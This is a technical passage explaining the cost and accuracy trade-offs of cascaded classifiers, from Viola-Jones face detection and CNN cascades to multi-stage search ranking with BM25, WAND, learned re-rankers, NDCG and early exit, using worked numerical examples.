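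The first two Viola–Jones stages are in the right order by this measure, because the first uses 2/0.5 = 4 features per unit of rejection and the second uses 10/0.8 = 12.5. The finished cascade can't be freely reordered, though, because each stage was trained on the errors of earlier stages. The rule is more useful for separate, ready-made tests, and it applies only when every test can reject a case but none can accept one early. In a judge cascade that accepts confident verdicts, changing the order changes which judge decides a case, and so may change the verdict.

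### When a cheap first stage pays

The simplest alternative to a two-stage cascade is to run the expensive second stage on everything. The cascade is cheaper if

c₁ + p·c₂ < c₂

or, after dividing by c₂ and rearranging,

p < 1 − c₁/c₂

If the first stage costs a tenth as much as the second, the cascade breaks even when it passes on 90 per cent of cases. If it costs half as much, it has to settle more than half of them. The share of the cost saved is

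1 − c₁/c₂ − p

so a first stage that costs a tenth as much and passes on 30 per cent of cases saves 60 per cent. Even if it passed on nothing, it could save no more than 90 per cent.

A similar test shows whether to put an extra stage in front of an existing cascade. Let C be the average cost of the existing cascade per case it receives. If this average stays the same for the cases that the new stage passes on, the new stage pays when

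c / (1 − p) < C

The left side is the ratio from the ordering rule. The cases that get through tend to be harder and cost more than average, so the real saving will probably be smaller.

These conditions leave out mistakes. Suppose the first stage wrongly rejects a share l of all cases that the second would have accepted, and each of these errors does as much harm as spending m on computation. The break-even point then falls to

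p < 1 − c₁/c₂ − l·m/c₂

If the first stage costs 1 unit per case (c₁) and the second costs 10 (c₂), and first-stage errors are ignored, a cascade costs less than running the second stage on every case as long as the first stage passes on fewer than 90 per cent of cases. That limit falls to 80 per cent if the first stage makes one error per thousand cases that the second stage would have avoided, and each such error does harm equal to 1,000 units (m). If each error did ten times as much harm, the cascade would cost more than running the second stage on every case, even if the first stage passed on almost nothing.

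### When positives are common

A good first stage for finding faces passes on nearly every face, so it saves almost nothing on the faces themselves. If π is the share of positives among all cases, d the first stage's detection rate and f its false positive rate, then

p = π·d + (1 − π)·f

Substituting this into the formula for the saving gives

1 − c₁/c₂ − f − π·(d − f)

The compute a cascade saves falls linearly as the share of positives rises. The following table assumes a first stage that takes a twentieth as much compute as the second, keeps 99 per cent of positives and passes on 10 per cent of negatives.

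| Share of positives | Share of cases passed on | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10% | 85% |
| 10% | 18.9% | 76% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 41% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 5% |
| 97% | 96.3% | −1% |

With this first stage, the cascade takes more computation than the second stage alone once positives make up more than about 96 per cent of cases. Face detectors operate near the top row, because very few windows contain faces. The same detector run on passport photographs already cropped to the face would be close to the bottom row.

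The share of positives matters less in a judge cascade that can accept either verdict early, because p then depends on how often the first judge is unsure. A set of close comparisons between two equally good models could require a lot of computation, like the passport photographs, because most cases would go through both stages.

### Optimizing accuracy and cost together

The original Viola–Jones training procedure has no target for speed, and Saberian and Vasconcelos object that a designer can't predict how much computation its other targets will lead to. Their own algorithm, FCBoost, makes the cost part of what the training minimizes:

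L = R_E + η·R_C

R_E measures classification errors with a loss function like AdaBoost's. R_C measures the average computation spent on a non-face, using an approximation of the expected-cost formula that is easier to minimize. R_C leaves out faces because they are too rare to contribute much. The designer chooses η, the weight given to computation. At η = 0, training ignores computation, and a higher η produces a faster but less accurate detector.

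FCBoost also chooses the number of stages. In each round, it finds the best feature to add to each existing stage and the best feature to start a new stage at the end. It then makes the single change that lowers L the most, so it adds a stage only when that helps more than enlarging an existing one.

Attaching an empty stage could distort this comparison by changing the cascade's output. Saberian and Vasconcelos avoid this by starting each new stage as a "neutral predictor", which leaves the output unchanged. In the version that worked better, the neutral predictor copies the previous stage's score. The cascade has already computed this score, so copying it adds no computation, and any change in L comes from the new feature. Later stages can then build on the earlier evidence, as in a soft cascade.

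With no penalty on computation (η = 0), FCBoost still added stages, but it built short cascades with many features in the early stages. With η = 0.04, it built much longer cascades and spread the features more evenly. In a small test with 50 rounds of training, ordinary AdaBoost misclassified 4.03 per cent of examples and computed all 50 features for each one. FCBoost misclassified 4.51 per cent, with average computation equivalent to 11.74 new features per example. Saberian and Vasconcelos suggest that FCBoost's error rate is slightly higher because it builds the cascade step by step and can't remove a stage once added, so it may miss the best solution.

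They then compared full face detectors on the MIT+CMU images. The following table also includes the original Viola–Jones detector, whose detection rate was measured at 95 false detections instead of 100.

| Detector | Detection rate at about 100 false detections | Average features per window |
|---|---|---|
| FCBoost | 91% | 11.38 |
| Multi-exit, an earlier boosting method | 88% | 80.73 |
| Viola–Jones, retrained | 83% | 45.33 |
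| WaldBoost, retrained | 80% | 28.80 |
| Viola–Jones, original | 92.9% | 8 |

FCBoost was both faster and more accurate than the three detectors that Saberian and Vasconcelos trained for comparison. All four began with the same 4,500 faces and 9,000 non-faces, so this is good evidence that FCBoost is the better automatic procedure. But the original Viola–Jones detector, which took weeks to train and used about 350 million non-faces, was slightly faster and more accurate than FCBoost, so the experiment doesn't show that automatic design beats careful hand-tuning with more data.

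The results for pedestrians give a closer comparison with the soft cascade, because an earlier soft-cascade detector used similar image data, ten channels describing colour and edges. That detector missed 30 per cent of pedestrians at one false detection per ten images and took 0.85 seconds per frame. FCBoost missed 23 per cent and took 0.80 seconds. Another detector also missed 23 per cent but took 16 seconds.

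### Saving expensive features for late stages

FCBoost assumes that all new features take the same amount of computation. This is reasonable for rectangle features, but not for a detector that can also use a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies many small learned filters across an image in successive layers. *Learning Complexity-Aware Cascades for Deep Pedestrian Detection* (Cai, Saberian and Vasconcelos, 2015) assigns each type of feature its own amount of computation. The simplest colour and edge features take 1 unit, differences between two of them take 2, and some more elaborate filters take 4 or 9. The first CNN feature used in a window takes many units, because the network computes a whole layer at once. Each further feature from the same layer takes only 1.

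For each candidate feature g, their algorithm calculates

value(g) = A(g) − η·s·Ω(g) / (m + 1)

Here A(g) is how well the feature separates the training examples at their current weights, Ω(g) is its cost, and m is the number of stages so far. The factor s is the share of training examples that are non-pedestrians and haven't yet been rejected. It plays the same role as the product p₁p₂… in the expected-cost formula. Once s has fallen from 1 to 0.01, a feature with a cost of 100 is penalized no more than a feature with a cost of 1 was at the start. The algorithm therefore tends to choose low-cost features first and high-cost ones later, even though no rule sets that order.

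Cai and colleagues trained a cascade of 2,048 stages, each a small decision tree. The first 200 stages used only the features that took the least computation, and the late stages mostly used features computed from the CNN. The simple differences, which cost 2, appeared throughout because they were useful even on hard windows. The next table compares this cascade with two others that could use the same features. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false positive levels.

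| How the features were chosen | Miss rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy alone | 22.4% | 2.69 |
| Cheapest type first, in an order set by hand | 25.5% | 0.28 |
| By accuracy and cost together | 23.8% | 0.28 |

Taking cost into account made the cascade nearly ten times faster but raised the miss rate by 1.4 percentage points. The hand-ordered cascade was just as fast but missed more pedestrians. As with the ordering rule, sorting by cost alone ignores how much each feature contributes.

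Cai and colleagues also added a much larger network, VGG, to the end of a stronger cascade that missed 18.9 per cent of pedestrians. Using the cascade only to select candidate windows, and scoring them with VGG alone, reduced the miss rate to 14.8 per cent. Combining VGG's score with the cascade's reduced it to 13.7 per cent with the same number of windows, and to 11.8 per cent with about ten times as many. With AlexNet, a weaker large network, discarding the cascade's score gave worse results than using the cascade alone. The cascade's score evidently contained information that the larger networks' scores lacked.

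### Neural cascades for faces

In the same year, Li, Lin and colleagues built every stage of a face detector from CNNs (*A Convolutional Neural Network Cascade for Face Detection*, 2015). A small network first processes a low-resolution copy of each window and rejects the easy non-faces, and two deeper networks check the rest. After each of these stages, another network adjusts the position of the remaining windows. According to Li and colleagues, this locates faces better and leaves fewer candidates for the later stages. Fewer candidates means a lower p in the cost formula. The detector processed 640-by-480-pixel images at 14 a second on a single processor core and 100 a second on a graphics processor (GPU).

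*Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector, MTCNN, that also uses three stages, from coarse to fine. It predicts the positions of faces and of facial landmarks such as the eyes. MTCNN ran in real time and was more accurate than the best earlier methods on two standard face detection benchmarks.

Most cascades were still trained one stage at a time, with finished stages left unchanged. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Training of Cascaded CNN for Face Detection*, trained all the networks together and reported better results on face detection benchmarks. Neural networks learn by passing error signals backwards through their layers. Joint training can also pass these signals from a late stage to an early one, so the early network can learn to improve the results of the whole cascade.

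### Sharing the computation across the image

The windows of a face detector overlap heavily. If a window of 24 by 24 pixels moves one pixel at a time, each pixel that isn't near the edge of the image lies in 576 windows of that size. A CNN that processes each window separately therefore applies its first filters to the same pixel hundreds of times.

*Exploit All the Layers*, by Yang, Choi and Lin, describes how general object detectors stopped repeating computation for each candidate region. R-CNN, an early design, ran its network separately on each of thousands of regions. Its successor, Fast R-CNN, applies the convolutional layers once to the whole image and looks up the results for each region, which made detection 10 to 100 times faster. The Viola–Jones integral image is an older example of the same idea. A single-pass detector shares even more of the computation, producing scores and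 positions for all locations together without a separate stage to examine candidates.

Sharing computation greatly reduces what a cascade can save. As an invented example, suppose an image has 50,000 windows and a network uses 2,000 units of computation per window when run separately on each. Running it on every window takes 100 million units. Adding a first stage that uses 1 unit per window and passes on 10 per cent of the windows reduces the total to about 10 million, a saving of about 90 per cent.

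Now suppose the network uses 1 million units to process the whole image at once, plus 2 units per window to read off the results, for a total of 1.1 million. The same first stage would add 50,000 units and save 90,000, a net saving of less than 4 per cent of the total. The network still has to use the shared million units if even one window survives, so the break-even condition now applies only to the units used per window. If reading off the results took less than the first stage's 1 unit per window, no rejection rate would make the first stage worthwhile.

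Early rejection can still help if a network does a lot of further work on each candidate. Yang and colleagues found that with tens of thousands of candidate regions, this work took up most of the detection time. They added small boosted classifiers after successive convolutional layers, with thresholds that kept 99 per cent of the positive training examples at each step. The classifiers use features the network has already computed, so c₁ is very small. They made candidate evaluation 3.2 times faster with only a slight loss of accuracy.

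### Face detectors in 2025 and 2026

Single-pass networks are now the usual choice for real-time detection. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes them as widely used for faces, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) describes YOLO, one family of these networks, as substantially faster than detectors with a separate candidate stage. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) treats Viola–Jones as the standard of an earlier period, though it lists cascades like MTCNN among the current types of detector.

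Even very limited hardware no longer requires a cascade. *LIMO* (2025), which proposes a low-power chip design for small devices, tests the design on face detection with a single network. OpenCV, a free software library for computer vision, includes a small single-pass detector called YuNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) runs both YuNet and a Viola–Jones cascade on a single photograph of the Apollo 11 crew. This is only an illustration, but YuNet finds the three faces and nothing else, while the cascade also reports a face in a piece of fabric.

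Kim and Jung (2026) give a broader comparison in *Weave Mamba Fusion*, using WIDER FACE, a benchmark with 393,703 labelled faces in 32,203 images. Average precision combines a detector's precision and recall at different thresholds into one score out of 100. WIDER FACE defines the easy and hard groups in the table.

| Detector | Easy faces | Hard faces | Network parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
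| MTCNN (cascade, 2016) | 85.1 | 60.7 | 0.12 |
| FaceBoxes (single-pass, 2017) | 85.9 | 55.7 | 1.01 |
| EResFD (single-pass, 2024) | 89.0 | 80.4 | 0.09 |
| WeaveFace (single-pass, 2026) | 94.3 | 87.1 | 0.34 |
| TinaFace (single-pass, 2020) | 97.0 | 93.4 | 37.98 |

MTCNN does far worse on hard faces than the recent detectors, including one with fewer parameters. Its cascade design isn't the only reason, since FaceBoxes, a single-pass detector from about the same time, scores even lower on hard faces. Much of the later improvement must have come from better network designs and training methods.

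MTCNN also remains competitive on easier images. *InfantFace* (2026) compares it with two later detectors, SCRFD and DSFD. On FDDB, an older set of ordinary photographs, all three have an average precision of at least 0.99 out of 1. On images of newborns in hospital, MTCNN scores 0.54, SCRFD 0.81 and DSFD 0.85.

It is also harder to judge a modern detector's running time by counting operations. For MTCNN, Kim and Jung list only 0.01 billion operations per image, far fewer than for any other detector in their comparison. They don't explain how this figure accounts for the later stages, whose work depends on the number of candidates in the image. In their own detector, they compared two ways of combining information from different image scales. One needed 11.2 billion operations and took 23.7 milliseconds, and the other needed 1.2 billion and took 23.3. They attribute the similar times to the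 time spent moving data in and out of memory. The number of features was a good measure of running time for Viola and Jones's detector, which spent most of its time computing them. On a GPU, a cascade could avoid most of the operations and still save little time, so c should be measured in seconds on the hardware that will run the cascade.

Faces are still rare among windows, and it is still easy to build a fast test that keeps nearly all the faces. But rejecting a window no longer saves much computation, because little of the computation is specific to that window. A fast test could still save time if it rejected whole images, such as frames from a camera in an empty corridor, because the detector would then also skip the computation that windows share. Whether it saved time overall would depend on the share of images that contain faces, which is usually much larger than the share of windows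 that do. Web pages don't overlap the way windows do, so a search engine that runs a large model on a query and a page together has to repeat most of that work for every page it considers.

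## How search engines rank in stages

A search engine builds the short list for its largest model in stages. Each stage handles fewer pages than the one before and does more computation on each page. The earlier example of a search for a wasp sting treatment shows how the stages work together.

### The inverted index and BM25

The engine prepares an inverted index before any query arrives. For every word, the index lists the pages that contain it and how often it appears on each. Looking up "wasp", "sting" and "treatment" gives three lists, and the engine doesn't score pages that appear on none of them.

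A standard score for this step is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each query word t found on page D:

BM25(D) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L_avg))

Here f is the number of times t occurs on the page, L is the page's length in words and L_avg is the average length. The engineers choose the constants k₁ and b, often 1.2 and 0.75. (k₁ has nothing to do with k, the number of candidates.) IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. If n of the N pages in the index contain the word, a common version is

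IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The following invented figures are for an index of a billion pages.

| Word | Pages containing it | IDF | Most it can add to a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wasp | 1 million | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| sting | 2 million | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| treatment | 50 million | 3.0 | 6.6 |

On a page of average length, a word's first occurrence adds its IDF to the page's score. Two occurrences add a total of 1.375 times the IDF, and five add 1.77 times. The total never exceeds 2.2 times the IDF, so a page gains little by repeating "wasp" a hundred times. Longer pages get less credit for the same count because they contain more of every word. On a page of twice the average length, two occurrences add only 1.07 times the IDF.

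An average-length page with "wasp" twice, "sting" five times and "treatment" once scores 23.5. The best page for the searcher has "sting" five times and "treatment" twice, but it uses "insect" instead of "wasp". BM25 doesn't count synonyms, so this page scores 15.1 and ranks 640th.

### Skipping pages that can't reach the top k

More than 50 million pages contain at least one of the three words. The engine doesn't have to score them all, because it has an upper limit on how much each word can add to a page's score. The best-known method that uses these limits is WAND (short for "weak AND"), which Andrei Broder and colleagues published in 2003.

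Suppose the engine needs the 100 best pages, and the lowest score in the top 100 so far is 21. A page with "sting" and "treatment" but no "wasp" can score at most 13.7 + 6.6 = 20.3, so it can't enter the top 100. The index stores each word's pages in numerical order, which lets WAND skip many such pages at once. If the next page is number 40 on the "treatment" list, number 55 on the "sting" list and number 900 on the "wasp" list, no page before number 900 can qualify, so WAND moves to page 900 on all three lists. WAND can skip more pages as it finds better ones, because the score needed to enter the top 100 rises.

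WAND can skip fewer pages when k is larger. With k at 1,000, the score needed to make the list can never rise above 15.1, because the list has to include the page in 640th place. WAND would then have to examine pages without "wasp" too, and would find the "insect" page among them.

Ding and Suel, who designed a faster variant that stores a maximum for each short block of a word's list, call this kind of skipping "safe" because it gives the same result as scoring everything. A face detector has no such guarantee, because its early rejections are based on results from training faces. But WAND is safe only relative to BM25's ranking, so a page that BM25 scores too low is still lost if it falls below rank k. Engineers can also set WAND to skip pages that might have narrowly qualified. In early tests on a standard web collection, WAND avoided more than 90 per cent of full score computations with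 almost no loss of precision or recall.

### Re-ranking the candidates

The 1,000 pages with the highest BM25 scores form the candidate set. The next stage is usually a learned ranking model, which combines many features of a page and a query into one score. *High Accuracy Retrieval with Multiple Nested Ranker* (Matveeva, Burges and colleagues, 2006) used about 400 features per page. Many were weighted word counts from the page's address, title, body text and anchor text (the words other sites use when they link to the page). If several sites link to the insect page with the words "wasp sting advice", the anchor text features can lift it from 640th place to, say, 30th.

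*Efficient Cost-Aware Cascade Ranking in Multi-Stage Retrieval* (Chen, Gallagher and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposing considerations in choosing which stage should compute a feature. Leaving a feature that takes a lot of computation to a late stage saves work, because the engine computes it for fewer pages. But later stages can reuse a feature without recomputing it, so a very useful one may belong near the beginning even if it takes a lot of computation.

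A neural re-ranker then scores perhaps the best 50 pages. It processes the query together with each page's text, so it can give a high score to a page about insect stings that answers a question about wasps. If a page is too long for the model, the engine splits it into passages, scores each one and uses the best score. Scoring every passage multiplies the computation. Some systems instead give a large language model the query and a batch of passages to rank. If the model takes 20 passages at a time and moves up the list in steps of ten, ranking 100 passages requires nine calls.

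The next table gives invented but plausible times for the whole query.

| Stage | Pages scored | Time per page | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted index and BM25, with skipping | 200,000 | 0.0001 ms | 20 ms |
| Learned ranking model | 1,000 | 0.02 ms | 20 ms |
| Neural re-ranker | 50 | 1 ms | 50 ms |
| Whole query | | | 90 ms |

Running the neural re-ranker on all 1,000 candidates would take a second, so the middle stage first reduces the number that reach it. The middle stages of a face detector similarly reduce the number of image windows that reach its largest stages.

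A neural network can also run in the earlier stages if its inputs take little computation to produce. *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search* describes a cascade of two simple neural networks. The first scores every document with a reduced set of features, and the second scores only the top k with the full set.

### Measuring a ranking

Recall at k is the share of all relevant pages that appear among the first k. It suits the early stages, where the order of the candidates hardly matters because a later stage will change it.

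The final list needs a measure that depends on order. The usual one is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Human assessors give each page a label, which in Matveeva and colleagues' data ranges from 0 for a poor match to 4 for an excellent one. The formula turns the label at each position j into a gain, divides it by a discount that grows with j, and adds up the results for the first k positions:

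DCG = Σ (2^label − 1) / log₂(j + 1)

NDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In this example, an engine returns three pages.

| Position | Label | Gain | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |

The contributions add up to 6.50. The best order would put the page labelled 3 first and the one labelled 2 second, for a DCG of 7 + 3/1.58 = 8.89. The NDCG is therefore 6.50/8.89, or 0.73. Moving the best page from third place to second would raise it to 0.83. Moving a page from tenth place to ninth would change the score far less, because the discounts at those places are nearly equal.

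Engineers also measure latency, the time from query to results. They look at the slowest queries as well as the average, since some queries take many times longer than the typical one. Some engineers include latency in the training objective. *Cascade Ranking for Operational E-commerce Search* (2017) describes a shopping search engine whose training adds a penalty if the response is too slow, for example over 150 milliseconds, or the list of results is too short.

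### Nested rankers

Matveeva and colleagues applied several learned rankers in succession to the results of a commercial search engine. The first re-ranked the engine's top 2,500 pages. The second re-ranked the best 1,000 of those, the third the best 100, and the fourth the best ten. Pages that missed a cut kept the rank they already had, so the final list still contained all 2,500 pages.

They mainly wanted to improve the results at the top of the list. Using four rankers took more computation than using the first alone, with 3,610 evaluations per query instead of 2,500. They expected the results to improve because the arrangement would compensate for a weakness in RankNet, the algorithm used to train all four.

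RankNet trains a neural network on pairs of pages. If page A has a higher label than page B, and the network gives them scores s_A and s_B, the penalty is

log(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The penalty is small when A scores well above B and large when B scores above A. It doesn't depend on where the two pages stand in the list, so correcting a pair near rank 2,000 counts as much as correcting one at the top. For one query, Matveeva and colleagues found that a further round of training corrected thousands of pairs by moving some barely relevant pages from below rank 2,000 to between 500 and 1,000. But the best pages also slipped a few places from the top, and a user would notice only that change. Across all queries, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the NDCG still rose and fell closely together, so the problem affected particular queries more than the average.

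Cutting the list before training the next ranker removes the distant pairs. A network trained on just the best 100 pages can reduce its penalty only by ordering those pages well. The table below shows the average NDCG for the top ten results after each ranker, with the simplest kind of network.

| Ranker | Pages it re-ranks | Trained on 3,514 queries | Trained on 23,407 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
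| First | 2,500 | 0.445 | 0.462 |
| Second | 1,000 | 0.460 | 0.467 |
| Third | 100 | 0.470 | 0.479 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0.473 | 0.483 |

The improvement of two to three points is modest but seems real, because repeating the smaller experiment with 11 random reorderings of the training data gave almost the same averages each time. The exact number of stages made little difference. Going directly from 2,500 pages to 100 gave a final NDCG of 0.473 in the smaller experiment and 0.480 in the larger one.

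The Viola–Jones detector also trains each stage on what the earlier ones let through, but it keeps every face in the training set and replaces only the non-faces. Matveeva and colleagues also deliberately dropped relevant pages that an earlier ranker had placed too low. They contrast this with boosting, which puts more weight on examples that earlier rounds got wrong, such as a relevant page at rank 1,800.

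They argue that losing these pages does little harm when the goal is a good top ten. The more convincing of their two reasons is that the first two cuts removed only a very small fraction of the relevant pages. The other is that pages that far down contribute nothing to the NDCG at any stage, which isn't enough on its own. A page at rank 1,001 contributes nothing because no later ranker can move it up, and if it is an excellent match, its absence from the top ten lowers the score.

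### Early exit inside one ranking model

Many learned rankers are additive, so a page's final score is the sum of the outputs of many small models. These models are usually regression trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about a page's features that end in a number. A ranker may have hundreds of trees, but the running score after 100 already roughly predicts the final score. The engine can therefore stop scoring pages that seem unlikely to rank high, as a soft cascade does with image windows that seem unlikely to contain a face.

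Cambazoglu and colleagues proposed several rules for this in *Early exit optimizations for additive machine learned ranking systems* (2010). Some compare a page's running score with a fixed threshold, and others compare it with the other candidates' scores. The next table applies three such rules to invented running scores for two queries. The engine must return two pages per query.

| Rule | Query 1: 3.1, 2.9, 2.8, 1.2, 0.4 | Query 2: 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
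|---|---|---|
| Keep scores of at least 1.0 | 4 pages | 0 pages |
| Keep the best three | 3 pages | 3 pages |
| Keep scores within 0.5 of second place | 3 pages | 2 pages |

The fixed threshold fails on the second query, where every page scores low but the engine still needs two. Keeping the best three always keeps enough pages, but on the second query it spends time on a third page that is unlikely to reach the top two. The third rule adapts to how close the scores are, and it always keeps at least two pages because its threshold is below the second-best score.

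Any of these rules can lose a page that the later trees would have moved up. A rule could be as safe as WAND if it stopped scoring a page only when the remaining trees could not close the gap. But with hundreds of trees left, a page's score could usually still change so much that the rule would stop early for hardly any page. Cambazoglu and colleagues accepted some risk and made scoring more than four times faster on queries from Yahoo, with almost no loss of quality.

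*Learning Early Exit Strategies for Additive Ranking Ensembles* (2021) describes a later method, LEAR, which learns the exit rule from data. LEAR pauses after a limited number of trees and uses a trained classifier, which can take the running scores into account, to predict which pages are unlikely to reach the final top k. In the paper's tests on two public datasets, scoring became three times faster on one with no loss in NDCG for the top ten, and more than five times faster on the other with a drop in NDCG of less than 0.05 per cent.

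An engine can also stop scoring all of a query's documents early and return the ranking it has so far. *Query-level early exit for additive learning-to-rank ensembles* (2020) reports that this made scoring up to 2.2 times faster and raised NDCG by up to 7.5 per cent. More trees evidently make the ranking worse for some queries, even though they help on average. Both figures are maximums, and the actual gain depends on recognizing those queries at the right moment.

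### The cascade ranking model of 2011

The methods described so far either add rankers to improve the results or speed up an already trained ranker. In *A cascade ranking model for efficient ranked retrieval*, Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011) trained a cascade for both quality and speed from the start.

Each stage of their cascade first applies a pruning rule, which discards some of the documents from the previous stage. A scoring function then computes one new feature for each remaining document and adds a weighted result to its running score. The stage sorts the documents by their new scores and passes them to the next stage. According to Chen and colleagues, each stage adds exactly one simple ranker, and because the scores accumulate, every earlier feature still counts towards the final order. In this respect, the model is closer to a soft cascade than to the original Viola–Jones detector,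 whose stages don't use earlier scores.

A pruning rule might discard a fixed share of the list, or set a threshold from the scores of the documents in it. Weiss and Taskar, whose *Structured prediction cascades* (2010) Wang and colleagues cite, place the threshold between the mean and the maximum score:

threshold = β · maximum + (1 − β) · mean

Suppose β is 0.5 and five documents score 9, 6, 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 5 and the threshold is 7, so only one document survives. If the scores are 6, 6, 6, 5 and 2, the mean is still 5 but the threshold is 5.5, so three survive. The rule removes more documents when one is clearly ahead than when several are close.

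The expected-cost formula for face detectors has a direct counterpart here. If stage t takes time c_t per document and scores n_t documents, the cost of a query is

C = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + n_K c_K

Pruning therefore lowers the cost of every later feature.

Wang and colleagues built the cascade with a modified version of AdaRank, a boosting algorithm for ranking. AdaBoost gives a weight to each training window, while AdaRank gives one to each training query. The original algorithm starts with equal weights P_i that add up to 1, then repeats these steps:

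1. For every available feature, rank each query's documents by that feature alone and measure the quality E_i of the ranking for query i, for example with NDCG.
2. Choose the feature with the highest weighted average quality, Σ P_i E_i.
3. Give it a vote of α = ½ log[Σ P_i (1 + E_i) / Σ P_i (1 − E_i)].
4. Rank the documents by the combined score so far, and increase the weight of the queries for which this ranking is poor.

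A feature with an average quality of 0.4 gets a vote of 0.42, and one with 0.2 gets 0.20. AdaRank pays no attention to how long a feature takes to compute. Wang and colleagues included that time in the choice, so that boosting selects whole stages by a combined measure of quality and cost. A simple measure of this kind is

T = E − γ · C

where γ is the weight the designer gives to cost. The following invented example compares three possible stages. The slow feature might count how often two query words occur near each other, which requires their positions on the page.

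| Possible stage | Quality E | Cost C | T with γ = 0 | T with γ = 0.01 | T with γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow feature, no pruning | 0.40 | 10 | **0.40** | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Slow feature after pruning to a fifth | 0.39 | 2 | 0.39 | **0.37** | 0.29 |
| Fast feature, no pruning | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | **0.31** |

If computing time doesn't matter, the best choice is to use the slow feature on every document. With a moderate weight on computing time, it is better to prune documents first and accept a small loss of quality. A higher weight favours the fast feature. FCBoost makes the same kind of trade-off for face detectors.

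The researchers tested the cascade on three standard collections of web pages. *A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research*, from the University of Waterloo, gives results from reruns of these experiments. The tests used 50 queries on Wt10g, which has about 1.7 million pages; 75 queries on Gov2, which has about 25 million pages from US government sites; and 25 queries on a part of ClueWeb09 with about 50 million pages. The table gives the NDCG for each method.

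| Method | Wt10g | Gov2 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query likelihood | 0.341 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Feature pruning | 0.349 | 0.472 | 0.297 |
| AdaRank | 0.355 | 0.474 | 0.309 |
| Cascade | 0.356 | 0.474 | 0.306 |

Query likelihood is a simple word-matching score, comparable to BM25. Feature pruning, the same group's method from the year before, saves time by dropping features from the model altogether. The cascade did better than both on all three collections, with an NDCG 4 to 11 per cent above query likelihood. It scored slightly higher than AdaRank on two collections and slightly lower on the third, but these differences are at most 0.004, too small to mean much with 25 to 75 queries.

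The abstract of *A cascade ranking model for efficient ranked retrieval* states that its cascades are faster and better than comparable ranking models. The reruns list only quality measures, so they can't confirm the speed gain. They support the claim that cascades rank better than feature pruning, but they show a tie with AdaRank. A tie would still be a good result for a model that discards documents along the way, since it would mean that discarding them did no visible harm.

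This model still sets no fixed time limit for a query, because γ only controls how heavily training penalizes computation. Lidan Wang's thesis, *Learning to Efficiently Rank* (2012), added a version that must return results within a time limit, which it meets by reducing both the number of documents and the number of features.

Chen and colleagues point out a different limitation. The 2011 algorithm can't use gradient-boosted trees, which had since become the strongest rankers for web search. Their own method separates the choice of features from the ranker. It first trains a simple linear model with a penalty on the features' costs:

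loss = ranking errors + λ · Σ c_i |w_i|

Here w_i is the weight of feature i and c_i is the amount of computation it requires. The formula leaves out a second, standard penalty on large weights. A feature takes just as much computation when its weight is tiny, so the aim is to reduce the weight to exactly zero for features that help too little for the computation they require. The features with nonzero weights then go to a tree-based ranker. A high λ leaves only a few features, which suits an early stage, and a lower λ leaves more for later stages.

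### What search took from face detection and what it changed

Wang and colleagues cite Viola and Jones, and their cascade works similarly. Both cascades use boosting to choose simple features one at a time, and compute later features only for cases that pass the earlier ones. Matveeva and colleagues don't cite the face detector, and arrived at a similar design from a problem with RankNet. Search engineers did, however, have to change what rejection means in a cascade.

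A face detector can classify each window on its own, but a ranking stage compares each document with its competitors, so it generally has to score the whole list before it can prune. This also makes labels harder to use in training, because whether a stage should keep a fairly relevant page depends on how many better pages there are.

The stages must also leave enough documents to fill the results list. An engine that needs ten results can't prune down to six, even if the other four are poor matches. Rank-based rules guarantee enough documents, while score-based rules also need a minimum number of documents to keep. The shopping search engine described above handles this in training by penalizing lists that are too short.

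Early mistakes matter less in web search than in face detection, mainly because documents can often replace each other. Suppose 20 pages would each answer a query equally well, and the first stage has an independent 30 per cent chance of losing each one. The chance that at least ten survive to fill the first page of results is about 98 per cent. A face detector whose first stage lost 30 per cent of faces would be of little use, because finding one person's face doesn't make up for missing another's. The closest equivalent in face detection is the group of overlapping windows around a single face, only one of which has to survive.

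Substitution helps much less when a query has only one good answer, such as the address of a particular clinic. The same first stage would then fail on three queries in ten. Matveeva and colleagues note that most of their queries had only a few relevant results, so their method worked mainly because the early rankers rarely lost a good page, and only partly because another page could replace it. For recommendation and advertising systems, *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as end-to-end recall, the share of a specified set of best items that survives every stage. By that measure, losing one of those items early counts as a miss even if the user would have liked its replacement just as much.

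## How many candidates to pass on and how to train the stages together

Engineers who build a multi-stage ranker have to decide how many documents each stage passes on. Passing on fewer saves computation but loses more of the relevant pages that the early stage ranked too low. They also have to decide whether to train the stages separately or together. Separate training is simpler, but an early ranker that orders the whole list well may not give the late ranker the best candidates.

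### Fixed and per-query cutoffs

The simplest choice is to use the same k for every query. The search for a wasp sting treatment needed a k of at least 640, because the best page ranked 640th. A search for a company's name might need only the first five pages. A fixed k therefore wastes computation on easy queries, loses good pages on hard ones, or both.

Suppose half of all queries need 50 candidates, 40 per cent need 300 and the remaining 10 per cent need 2,000. A fixed k of 2,000 serves them all. Giving each query only what it needs would take an average of

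0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 345

candidates, which saves 83 per cent of the late stage's work. A fixed k of 345 would take the same computation but fail the hardest tenth of queries.

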